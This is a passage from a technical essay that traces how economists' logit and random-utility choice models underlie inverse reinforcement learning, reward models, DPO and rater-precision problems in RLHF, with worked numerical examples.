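Putting the noise on routes instead of actions changes the predictions. Suppose all three of the driver's routes take five minutes. The route model gives each a probability of one third. Ramachandran and Amir's model splits the probability evenly at the first fork and again at the junction, so the direct road gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Ziebart and colleagues object that routes with equal rewards should have equal probabilities, and that under the action model the best route may not be the most likely one. Their objection is reasonable, but the 50–25–25 split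 is easier to believe if the north and south roads are near-duplicates.

They compared the two models using GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. On 7,403 trips withheld from the fitting, the route model's most likely path shared 78.8% of its distance with the path taken, against 77.3% for the action model and 72.4% for a model that predicts the fastest route. The route model also assigned a typical withheld path nearly three times the probability that the action model did, though part of that gain may come from restricting the route model to reasonably good paths. The differences are statistically significant, but applying the noise to whole routes instead of individual actions increased the shared distance by only 1.5 percentage points. Learning the drivers' preferences, instead of assuming they want the fastest route, increased it by at least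 4.9 points.

### When chance decides part of the route

The 2008 model has a more serious problem when outcomes depend partly on luck. Its approximate solution weights each path by exp(reward) times the probability of the chance events along it. An action's probability is then proportional to the average of exp(reward) over its possible outcomes, whereas in the ordinary logit model it is proportional to exp(average reward).

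In the earlier example, a person with square-root utility chooses between £36 for sure (utility 6) and an even chance of £100 or nothing (utility 10 or 0). At precision 1, ordinary logit gives a 27% chance of taking the gamble. In the path model, the gamble's weight is (e¹⁰ + e⁰)/2, about 11,014, and the sure amount's weight is e⁶, about 403, so the chance rises to 96.5%. The model treats the lucky outcome almost as if the person could choose it. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields, Rawat and Rust (2026) attribute this bias towards risk to the entropy measure, which counts randomness in the world as well as in the person's choices.

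*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) corrected the earlier model by using causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the person's actions, given what the person has seen so far. The two models agree when each action has a certain outcome.

The solution works backwards from the end. In each state, the model chooses action probabilities π(a) to maximise

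Σ π(a)Q(a) − (1/λ) Σ π(a) ln π(a)

which is the expected value plus an entropy bonus. The maximum has the logit form. If we write V for (1/λ) ln Σ exp(λQ(a′)), then ln π(a) equals λ[Q(a) − V], and substituting this into the expression above leaves exactly V. So V is the value of being in that state, and it feeds into the action values one step earlier.

### Rust's bus engines

John Rust had written down the same recursion in 1987 while studying how a maintenance manager in Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month which of the city's bus engines to replace. Running an old engine is cheap this month but risks a breakdown later, so the manager has to look ahead. Mileage didn't fully predict the manager's decisions, so Rust extended McFadden's random utility model to choices over time. In every period, each action value Q(s, a) gets a fresh shock that only the manager sees.

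With independent Gumbel shocks, the choice probabilities are logit. To plan ahead, the manager also needs to know what a future state is worth on average, before its shocks arrive. The highest total of action value and shock in that state is below x only if every total is. Leaving aside a constant that sets the mean of the shocks to zero, the probability of this is the product of the separate Gumbel probabilities:

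exp(−exp(−λx) × Σ exp(λQ(s, a)))

This is another Gumbel distribution with the same spread, shifted to the right by (1/λ) ln Σ exp(λQ(s, a)). The average value of the state is therefore

V(s) = (1/λ) ln Σ exp(λQ(s, a))

and the action values follow from it:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a)V(s′)

The formula for V is known as the soft maximum. It lies a little above the highest Q and approaches it as precision grows.

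These are the equations of maximum causal entropy. The two models give identical choice probabilities for every reward function if each shock adds to the reward, the shocks are independent Gumbel draws with the same spread, and they are drawn afresh in every period and don't affect what happens next. The discount factor and the beliefs about transitions must also match. The entropy bonus equals the average shock of the action the person chooses. For the person offered the sure £36, the bonus is 0.58, the difference between average utility if the noise is changing taste (6.31) and if it is error (5.73).

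The two models differ in meaning. In Rust's model, the manager never randomises and has a good reason for every choice, while in the machine-learning version, the bonus rewards randomness itself. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why a person would care about the entropy of their own behaviour.

Ramachandran and Amir's model is not part of this equivalence, because the person in it chooses noisily today but perfectly from tomorrow onwards. Cundy and Filan describe a third version, in which the person anticipates their own future errors but gets no bonus for them. The table applies all three versions to the driver at the first fork, with precision 1. The direct road takes five minutes, and the route through the junction takes five or six.

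| What the driver expects to do at the junction | Value of heading there | Chance of heading there |
|---|---|---|
| Choose perfectly | −5.00 | 50.0% |
| Sometimes take the slow road by mistake | −5.27 | 43.3% |
| See two fresh shocks and take the better total | −4.69 | 57.8% |

In all three versions, the driver goes north at the junction 73.1% of the time, so an analyst can't distinguish the versions from choices made there. At the first fork, the versions differ in whether a further choice counts as an advantage. An analyst who knows how long the other roads take and sees drivers split evenly at this fork would infer that the direct road is equivalent to 5.00, 5.27 or 4.69 minutes of travel, depending on the version. The last version also reproduces the route model, in which the two routes through the junction have a combined probability of 57.8%.

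Even with the right version, choices don't determine the reward, because they reveal only differences between action values, and many reward functions produce the same differences. In an extreme example from Rawat and Rust, if the reward for each action is set to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, the model fits the behaviour perfectly, whatever the person wants. Such a reward can predict badly once actions lead to different places, as when a city changes its road layout. Economists usually deal with this ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. In a 2026 study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, Lee and colleagues set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. If such an assumption is wrong, the inferred rewards are wrong too, even though the model fits just as well.

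### Borrowed and reinvented

Ziebart and colleagues cite Jaynes in their 2008 paper, but not Luce, McFadden or Rust. Ramachandran and Amir mention economics as a field with related problems of eliciting preferences, but they take their formula from physics and describe it in terms of energy and temperature. Rawat and Rust (the Rust of the bus engines) accordingly say that the two fields have independent origins and have converged. *RL vs IRL; McFadden's Binary Choice*, a set of course notes, more bluntly calls maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning a rediscovery of Rust's 1987 algorithm, and credits roboticists at Carnegie Mellon with demonstrating this in 2021. That is a fair description of the causal version, which, like Rust's algorithm, solves the soft-maximum recursion for a trial reward, compares the predicted behaviour with the data and adjusts the reward, but it is less fair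 to the 2008 version, which gives different answers when chance is involved. Rawat and Rust also cite a more recent rediscovery, a 2024 paper that derived the same policy from Gumbel shocks.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, suggests why the two fields overlooked each other's work. Economists, in an "inference culture", try to recover preferences and treat the best policy as a by-product, while reinforcement learning researchers, in a "control culture", try to find a policy that works. The two fields also use the word "model" for different things.

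Other researchers did borrow openly. *LESS is More* (2020), a robotics paper on inferring rewards from human demonstrations, begins with Luce's choice axiom. Recent work treats the two traditions together. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents Gumbel shocks and the entropy bonus as two ways to derive the same choice rule, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) develops statistical methods for both traditions.

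The logit is now the default for demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called maximum causal entropy the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the three most common assumptions about behaviour: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy. The last two are logit models. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a model of route preferences at Google Maps, with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

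### Comparisons and reward models

Many tasks are hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents by showing people pairs of short clips of behaviour and asking which was better. With about 900 of these comparisons, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip. A neural network assigned a reward to each moment of a clip, and the clip's total reward served as its value in the two-option logit formula. Unlike most of the work on demonstrations, the paper acknowledges borrowing the formula, and credits Bradley and Terry as well as Luce.

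Training consists of making the observed answers as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's answer, which makes it the negative log-likelihood of a binary logit:

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + exp(−gap))]

where the gap is the reward of the clip the rater chose minus the reward of the other. If the network puts the chosen clip ahead by 1, the probability is 73.1% and the loss is 0.313. If it puts the chosen clip behind by 1, the probability is 26.9% and the loss is 1.313. The two losses always differ by exactly the size of the gap, so a confident error costs the network about as much as it was confident.

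The gradient from each label moves the gap between the two clips' predicted rewards toward the clip the rater preferred, and its size equals the probability the model gave to the other clip. When the gap is 1, a label that agrees with the model has a gradient of size 0.269, and one that disagrees has a gradient of size 0.731 in the opposite direction. If 73.1% of labels agree, the gradients cancel and the gap stays at 1. More generally, the fitted gap equals the log odds that raters prefer one clip to the other. The rewards in a reward model therefore measure how consistently people agree. They measure how much better one option is only to the extent that people agree more consistently when the difference matters more.

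Christiano and colleagues modified the logit by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, reasoning that people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. Economists would call this a tremble, with ω = 0.1.

| Gap in the network's rewards | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if it disagrees | Loss with tremble, label agrees | Loss with tremble, label disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
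| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.345 | 1.231 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 3.049 | 0.097 | 2.379 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 10.000 | 0.051 | 2.995 |

The tremble has little effect when the two options are close, but it stops the loss from rising above 3.0, so one careless click on an easy pair can't change the reward function much. The standard reward-model loss in Zeng and colleagues' 2026 tutorial on language models has no such term.

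Some developers ask raters to rank several answers instead of comparing two. The Plackett–Luce model extends the logit to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the options, then the best of those left, and so on. If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is

[e² / (e² + e + 1)] × [e / (e + 1)] = 0.665 × 0.731 = 48.6%

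A random utility model gives the same probability if the rater draws one Gumbel shock for each answer and ranks the answers by utility plus shock. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, it split rankings into pairs and treated them as separate comparisons. This is only an approximation, because it amounts to drawing new shocks for each pair. In this example, treating the three pairs separately gives a 13% probability to circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A, or the reverse), which no ranking can contain.

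### Direct preference optimization

In the standard method, a developer fits a reward model to comparisons and then uses reinforcement learning to make a language model's answers score higher. Reward models are unreliable on text unlike anything the raters saw, so the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The best policy has the same form as the choices of a person who pays a penalty for departing from a default pattern. For a prompt x, it gives the answer y the probability

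π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1.

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can turn this around and express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

Z(x) is very hard to compute, because it sums over every possible answer. But two answers to the same prompt share it, so it cancels from the gap between their rewards. Putting that gap into the comparison loss gives direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model:

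gap = β ln [π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β ln [π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]

This method still models the human as a Bradley–Terry rater. But β now multiplies a difference inside a logistic curve, which is where economists put the precision parameter. Reward learning also often uses β for the rationality parameter, so readers can easily mistake a low β for an assumption that raters are careless. (Economists also use β for the discount factor.)

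Suppose 73.1% of raters prefer one of two answers and the reference model is equally likely to give either.

| β | Fitted reward gap | Predicted share of raters who prefer the better answer | Tuned model's odds of giving the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 73.1% | 22,026 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73.1% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 2.7 to 1 |

Changing β changes how far the language model moves in response to the raters, but not how the raters themselves are described. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the tuned model gives the two answers in the same proportions as the raters chose them. With β = 0.1, a common setting, it almost never gives the answer that 27% of raters preferred. If β has a counterpart in economics, it is the inverse of the language model's own precision.

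Rater error still affects the outcome. If raters have precision λ, the fitted gap is λ times the true difference in reward. The tuned model's odds depend on λ/β, so halving the raters' precision affects the tuned model in the same way as doubling the penalty. A developer who picks the β that gives the best results compensates for the raters' noise without measuring it. When every rater prefers the same answer, however, the best-fitting gap has no upper limit, so no positive β keeps the language model close to its reference unless training stops early.

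### Everything as a choice

In 2020 Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proposed that demonstrations, comparisons and many other kinds of feedback are special cases of one model, which they called reward-rational choice. In this model, feedback is a choice among the options the person had. The analyst lists those options, works out what robot behaviour each one stands for, and assumes that the person chose by the logit formula, with the value of each option equal to the average reward of its behaviour.

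| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Any possible path | That path |
| Comparison | Either of two clips | The behaviour in the clip |
| Push on a robot's arm | Any possible push, or none | The robot's path after the push |
| Off switch | Press it or leave it | Stopping, or carrying on |
| Written reward function | Any reward function the designer might have written | What a robot does when it optimises that function |

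The model is appealing because it lets a robot learn even from a person's inaction. Suppose stopping the robot has reward 0, and the robot thinks its current plan is equally likely to have reward 2 or −2. At precision 1, a Boltzmann-rational person leaves the off switch alone 88% of the time if the plan is good and 12% of the time if it is bad. An untouched switch therefore raises the probability that the plan is good from 50% to 88%. This inference will badly mislead the robot if the person has left the room, because the switch would then stay untouched whether the plan was good or bad.

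Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that researchers have also applied the formula to entire policies and to ordinary language. They list Luce's axiom, maximum entropy and the energy used in deliberating among its justifications, and suggest random utility models as an alternative. But random utility models with independent Gumbel shocks give the same probabilities as the formula, so switching to them makes a difference only if the shocks take another form. The paper's stronger objection is that people depart from optimal choice systematically, for example through framing effects and loss aversion, which random noise around the optimal choice cannot describe.

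Reward-rational choice also makes it easy to combine several kinds of feedback, since their likelihoods multiply. But a push on a robot's arm, a click on a preferred clip and a carefully written reward function are unlikely to be equally reliable, so each needs its own precision. The formula doesn't specify these precisions, which determine how much weight each kind of feedback gets.

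## The precision parameter and what happens when it varies

Using a single precision for every choice does no harm if the reward can take any scale, because choices identify only the product of precision and value. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) states the general result that a common precision multiplies every reward by the same number and changes nothing else.

The trouble starts when precision differs between questions, people or kinds of feedback and the analyst assumes that it doesn't.

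### Unequal noise changes the weights

Suppose raters compare answers that differ either in accuracy or in length, and that the true value of one unit of each is 1. They judge the length pairs with precision 2, because they can see a difference in length at a glance, and the accuracy pairs with precision 0.5, because accuracy takes checking. An analyst who assumes precision 1 throughout will fit a weight of 2 for length and 0.5 for accuracy.

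If an answer is two units more accurate than its rival but one unit shorter, its true reward is 1 higher, but its fitted reward is 1 lower. More comparisons of the same kind only make the analyst more confident in the wrong weights.

Adonis Yatchew and Zvi Griliches showed in 1985 that unmodelled heteroskedasticity, or noise whose variance differs across observations, makes probit estimates inconsistent, meaning that they stay wrong however much data the analyst collects. The same is true of logit. In linear regression, unequal noise makes the usual standard errors wrong but leaves the coefficients right on average, because the analyst observes an amount and the noise around it averages out. In a choice model, the analyst observes only how often people pick each option, which depends on both precision and value.

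Computing "robust" standard errors, a common response to unequal noise, doesn't help here. These standard errors don't assume that the noise is the same size everywhere, so they correctly measure the uncertainty around the estimate, but they leave the estimate itself wrong. In a simulation by Stata, a maker of statistical software, a probit model that ignored unequal noise gave average marginal effects far from the truth, and tests rejected the true value in every sample, with or without robust standard errors.

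Differences in precision between raters also distort the fit, even if those differences are unrelated to the question. Suppose half the raters have precision 3, half have precision 0.2, and all agree on the rewards. When two answers differ by 1, 75.1% of raters pick the better one. When they differ by 4, 84.5% do. The fitted gaps are 1.1 and 1.7, so the second looks about one and a half times as large as the first instead of four times. This happens because the careful raters are already almost unanimous at the smaller gap, while the careless ones respond only weakly to either.

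### Pooling data sets

Researchers in marketing and transport met the problem when they combined surveys with records of real behaviour. Suppose a survey of commuters gives a weight of −0.3 for each extra minute and −0.6 for each extra pound, while records of their trips give −0.1 and −0.2. A minute is worth 50p in both data sets, so the commuters may have the same tastes and choose more consistently in the survey, rather than care three times as much about both time and money when they fill it in.

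In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test of whether two data sets differ only in precision. The analyst stacks the data sets and estimates a single set of tastes. Because only the relative precision is identified, the analyst fixes the precision of one data set at 1 and estimates the other's. If separate tastes for each data set fit significantly better, the data sets differ in more than precision. Otherwise, the analyst can pool the data and test whether the two precisions are equal.

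Reward learning could use the same method to combine demonstrations with comparisons, provided both reflect the same reward. The method would be harder to use for individual raters, because a rater who cares more about everything makes the same choices as one who is more careful. Louviere and others have argued that much of what looks like variation in taste is variation in precision. Stephane Hess and John Rose warned in 2012 that models meant to separate the two may not be able to.

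### Risk and patience inferred with a fixed precision

In reward learning terms, the earlier choice between $5 for sure and a gamble on $60 has one state and two actions, and each action's value is its expected utility. With precision fixed at 1, strong utility with a logistic curve is therefore a model of a Boltzmann-rational agent. A robot that uses this model to infer someone's risk aversion will have the same problem economists found. Past a certain point, the model predicts that more risk-averse people gamble more, so two very different attitudes to risk can fit the same choices.

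This is a deduction from the formulas, since the economists proved their results for lotteries and dated payments. The same reasoning applies to patience. Suppose a person at a fork can walk three steps to a prize worth 10 or six steps to a prize worth 15, with no further choices on the way. With discount factor γ, the near prize has a discounted value of 10γ³ and the far one 15γ⁶.

| Discount factor | Gap in favour of the near prize | Chance of choosing it at precision 1 |
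|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.00 | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | −0.68 | 33.6% |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 76.6% |
| 0.7 | 1.67 | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 73.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 56.4% |

The most impatient person in the table chooses almost at random, because both prizes are worth almost nothing to them at the fork. Someone who takes the near prize 73.4% of the time could have a discount factor of 0.5 or 0.82. If they take it 95% of the time, no discount factor produces that rate, and the robot's best fit is about 0.69.

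Most reward models avoid this problem because they give each answer its own score, so the gap between two answers can be as large as needed to fit the data. The problem appears when precision is fixed and one parameter controls both which option is better and by how much. Estimating precision together with that parameter helps, under the conditions on scale that Conte and Hey gave for risk aversion, but it requires data on more than one kind of choice.

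### Guessing too high and guessing too low

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested how a wrong precision affects a robot that learns from several kinds of feedback. Earlier work had mostly set precision to 1 or another convenient constant, whether people were steering a robot or saying which of two paths they preferred.

Their test world was a grid of 10 by 10 tiles in four colours, with a goal in one corner. The reward function gave each colour a value, and they scaled the four values so that their squares added up to 1. Without this fixed scale, a wrong common precision would have been harmless.

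To estimate precision, Ghosal and colleagues had the simulated person pursue four rewards that the robot already knew, giving feedback five times for each. The robot then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward. They scored the robot by regret, where 0 means it did as well as if it had known the reward and 1 means it did no better than moving at random.

When the simulated person was very noisy, a robot that assumed a precision of 1 did much worse than one that had estimated the precision first. The robot that estimated it did about as well as one that had been told the true value. Assuming 1 lost little when the person's true precision was higher. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing low when the precision is uncertain.

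The main reason is overconfidence. Suppose a robot thinks a driver is equally likely to dislike or enjoy longer trips, with each extra minute worth −1 or +1, and then sees the driver take a road that is one minute slower. If the robot assumes precision 0.1, its belief that the driver enjoys longer trips rises from 50% to 52.5%. At precision 1 it rises to 73.1%, and at precision 5 to 99.3%. If the driver dislikes longer trips and just missed a turn, a robot that assumes precision 5 is almost certain of something false. More generally, when a person makes a mistake, the probability the model assigns to it under the true reward falls at least exponentially as the assumed precision rises.

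Ghosal and colleagues also offer a flawed proof that guessing low is safe when the person never errs. It claims that the true reward then has the highest likelihood at any assumed precision, but it leaves out the denominator of the logit formula, and the claim is false. Suppose the true values of red and blue tiles are 0.6 and 0.8, and a perfect chooser takes one red tile over nothing. Values of 1 and 0 make that choice more probable than the true values do at any positive precision. The case for guessing low therefore depends on the simulations, and even there a low guess made the estimated tile values less accurate, although it did little harm to the robot's behaviour.

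Underestimating the precision can also lead the robot to request the wrong kind of feedback. In one test, the robot could choose among demonstrations, with a true precision of 0.1, presses of a stop button, with a precision of 1, and comparisons, with a precision of 10. When it assumed a precision of 1 for all three, it undervalued comparisons. Using the correct precisions to choose which feedback to request made a large difference.

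Even when all kinds of feedback had the same precision, demonstrations were the most informative only if that precision was high. When it was low, comparisons were the most informative. A careless, low-precision demonstrator can take many paths that reveal little about the reward, whereas the robot can choose to compare two paths for which either answer would be informative.

### Biased people and real people

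The logit model is wrong about people who make systematic mistakes, but fitting its precision can still reduce the regret of a robot that learns from them. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person who neglected the future and paid too much attention to the most intense moments. The robot's regret was 0.37 with precision set to 1, 0.11 with fitted precision and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. The standard errors were about 0.1, so the last two are hard to tell apart.

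Fitting precision did not help with optimism, where the person overestimates the chance of good outcomes. The best-fitting precision for an optimist varied a lot from one reward to another, so a value learned on the calibration tasks was little use on a new task. The rewards of very short-sighted people were also hard to infer, because almost every candidate reward explained their behaviour equally well.

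In these cases, the fitted precision depends on both how well the model describes the person and how consistently the person chooses. Someone who always follows the same rule can still get a low precision if the model doesn't account for that rule.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The tile values stayed on the screen throughout. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations awkward by running the game at six steps a second and having the marker keep sliding if nobody pressed a key. For each reward, they estimated precision from the other four. This improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and, more clearly, inference when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no clear difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which people answered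 almost perfectly. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

Getting the calibration data is the harder problem. You can tell someone to pretend that red tiles are worth 0.6, but it isn't obvious how to make a rater pretend to have a known set of values about medical advice. Even if you could, the rater might judge more or less carefully when pretending.

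### Precision as the cost of paying attention

One theory of why precision might vary is that people choose how closely to look at their options. Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* models a person who doesn't know what the options are worth but can learn anything they like about them. The model subtracts utility for this learning in proportion to how much it reduces the person's uncertainty, measured by entropy.

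Write g(v) for the prior probability that the options' payoffs are v, P(i|v) for the probability of choosing option i in that case, and P₀(i) for the average of P(i|v) over all the cases. The person maximises the average payoff minus κ times the information used:

Σ g(v) Σ P(i|v) vᵢ − κ Σ g(v) Σ P(i|v) ln [P(i|v)/P₀(i)]

Raising P(i|v) a little also raises P₀(i), but this effect cancels against another term in the derivative. At the best choice, what remains must be the same for every option:

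vᵢ − κ ln [P(i|v)/P₀(i)] = m(v)

Solving for P(i|v) and making the probabilities add up to 1 gives

P(i|v) = P₀(i) exp(vᵢ/κ) / Σ P₀(j) exp(vⱼ/κ)

Precision is therefore 1/κ, the inverse of the cost of information. The formula looks like the earlier one with default shares, but here the defaults come from what the person expects before looking. If all the options look alike in advance, the defaults are equal and the formula reduces to the ordinary logit model.

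When the options don't look alike, prior expectations can strongly influence the choice. Suppose a rater gets a payoff of 1 for picking the better of two answers and 0 otherwise, and information costs 0.5 per unit. A rater who initially thinks either answer is equally likely to be better picks the better one 88% of the time. If the longer answer has been better in 80% of past cases, the rater picks it 98% of the time when it is better and 53% of the time when it is worse. If information costs 1 per unit, a rater who is already more than 73% sure which answer is better will choose without examining the answers.

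### Close or hidden

Xing applies this idea to reward modelling, and lets both the cost of information and the default differ from one comparison to the next. The log odds of preferring answer i to answer j are

ℓ(i, j) = η(i, j) + β(i, j) × [R(i) − R(j)]

where R is the reward the rater would assign after thinking it through, β is precision and η is the default, which can include a habit of picking the first answer or the tidier one. Xing doesn't derive this formula fully from rational inattention. The theory gives it for a person who faces particular evidence, and Xing adopts it as a simple description of rating in general.

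In Xing's terms, a comparison can be hard because the answers are close or because the difference is hidden. If two answers differ by 0.1 and raters have precision 1, 52.5% of them will pick the better one. The share is the same if the answers differ by 2 and precision is 0.05. A Bradley–Terry model treats both pairs as near-ties. But one answer in the second pair might contain a dangerous error that few raters notice, which is the kind a developer would most want to catch.

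More votes don't help much with hidden differences. If two answers differ in value by 1, identifying the better one with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 votes at precision 1 and at least 325 at precision 0.1. Even unlimited votes reveal only the product of precision and the difference in value, so the hidden error still looks trivial.

### Right majorities and a wrong ranking

Unequal precision can also mean that no set of rewards fits the data. If rewards explain the log odds, then the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once. Xing also proves the converse, that some set of rewards fits exactly if the log odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons.

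In Xing's main example, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. Raters can easily see that B is better than C, but they struggle to see what is good about A. The table uses precisions of 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C, and 2 for B against C, with the same number of votes on each pair.

| Pair | True gap | Log odds | Share choosing the better answer | Share that the fitted model predicts |
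|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 0.4 | 59.9% | 46.9% |
| A or C | 2 | 0.4 | 59.9% | 72.8% |
| B or C | 1 | 2.0 | 88.1% | 75.2% |

In every pair, the majority prefers the better answer. But the log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, and they would have to sum to zero for any set of rewards to fit them exactly. The fitted Bradley–Terry model assigns rewards of 0.98 to A, 1.11 to B and 0 to C, so it ranks B, the second-best answer, first.

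When every pair gets the same number of votes, a Bradley–Terry model ranks the answers by their total votes. With 100 votes on each pair, A gets about 120 and B about 128, because B wins so many easy votes against C. The model therefore ranks B above A. A developer who used only the majority in each pair would get the ranking right.

That works only because the example has no defaults. Xing shows that once defaults can differ between pairs, any set of rewards can explain any set of vote shares, so neither a larger network nor more votes will recover the true rewards.

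The loop test can also miss defaults. If raters consistently favor confident prose, each answer gets a bonus for confidence, and the bonuses cancel around every loop just as rewards do. The model then fits perfectly, and the bonus becomes part of the reward. Passing the test shows that some score explains the votes, but that score may not measure what the raters would value on reflection.

### What votes and response times reveal

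Xing ran the loop test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. Xing split the log odds into a part that some set of scores could reproduce and a cyclic part that no scores could. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured by weighted squares. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would rarely reach 4.2% (p = 0.008).

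No single score per model explains these votes exactly, but the best set of scores comes very close. It loses 0.0034 bits per vote, and part of that is sampling noise. The evidence against a single score also weakens when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). The result doesn't clearly point to attention either, because the votes pool many people and prompts, and people who want different things could produce the same cycles.

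A second data set comes from a perception experiment, which has the advantage that the right answers are known. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Precision, measured per step of difference between the bars, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. When the bars differed by one step, the best judge was right about 94% of the time and the worst about 61%. Some of that spread may come from differences in eyesight, which the formula can't separate from differences in effort.

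People also answered faster when the difference was larger, taking 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), whereas the response time carried 0.035 bits. That is still very little, but it adds up over many answers. Companies that collect ratings usually have the response times already.

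It's less clear that response times would reveal a subtle error in an answer. In the bar experiment, everything relevant was visible. A rater who doesn't notice the error has no reason to hesitate, and may vote as quickly as someone who finds the choice easy.

Each extra second spent looking at a bar was also associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one full step of real difference between the bars. Looking at a bar longer might make people choose it, or people might look longer at the bar they have already decided on.

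### A separate precision for each comparison

If choices alone can't separate precision from reward, a developer has to bring in something else. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model as a judge. For each comparison, the judge estimates the probability D that the rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy. The precision for that comparison is then

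β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which precision falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls.

For example, with k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a label gets a precision of 0.98 if the judge assigns it a 10% probability of being biased, and 0.02 if the judge assigns it 90%. Suppose three raters pick the biased answer to a question and one picks the sound answer. If every label has precision 1, the fitted reward is 1.1 higher for the biased answer. If the judge's estimates instead give the three biased labels a precision of 0.02 and the sound one 0.98, the fitted reward is 3.6 higher for the sound answer.

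Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias, with simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained in the usual way gave the right answer about 1.7% of the time, whether the fixed precision was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. This is expected, since a single fixed precision can't change which answer the majority prefers. Trained with the judge's precisions, the model was right 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before any of this training.

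The improvement depended heavily on how reliably the judge recognised each bias. Results improved by over 80 percentage points for each of the 21 biases that it recognised more than 85% of the time, but hardly improved for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. The method needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge, and a validation set with known right answers to choose k and θ.

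The formula contains a precision parameter, but it doesn't describe how anybody chooses, because precision depends on which answer the rater picked and so the model's probabilities for the two answers don't add up to 1. In the example with four raters, they are 97% for the sound answer and 48% for the biased one. The method gives less weight to votes the judge disagrees with. That is reasonable when the question has a right answer, as these questions did. On a matter of taste, it would replace the raters' preferences with the judge's, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism.

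### Answers with a spread

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, attach the noise to the answers instead. Each answer has an average reward r and a standard deviation s, which is large when people disagree about it. The probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is the area under a standard normal curve up to

(r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

This is the probit model with a precision that depends on the pair. An even split can now mean that the averages are close or that the spreads are wide.

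Comparisons alone don't uniquely determine the averages and spreads. Fang and colleagues prove that doubling all of them together, or adding a constant to every average, leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is the harmless rescaling from the start of this section, and it doesn't affect which answers have the wider spread. But when Fang and colleagues trained a model of this kind on comparisons alone, its averages and spreads were also strongly correlated, which suggests that training didn't separate the two well in practice.

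Their solution is to collect two yes-or-no labels for each answer, one for whether its quality is above a low threshold and one for whether it is above a high threshold. The distance between the thresholds provides a unit of measurement, which comparisons lack. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people put an answer above the low threshold and 50% put it above the high one, its average is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If only 69% put it above the low threshold and 50% still put it above the high one, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

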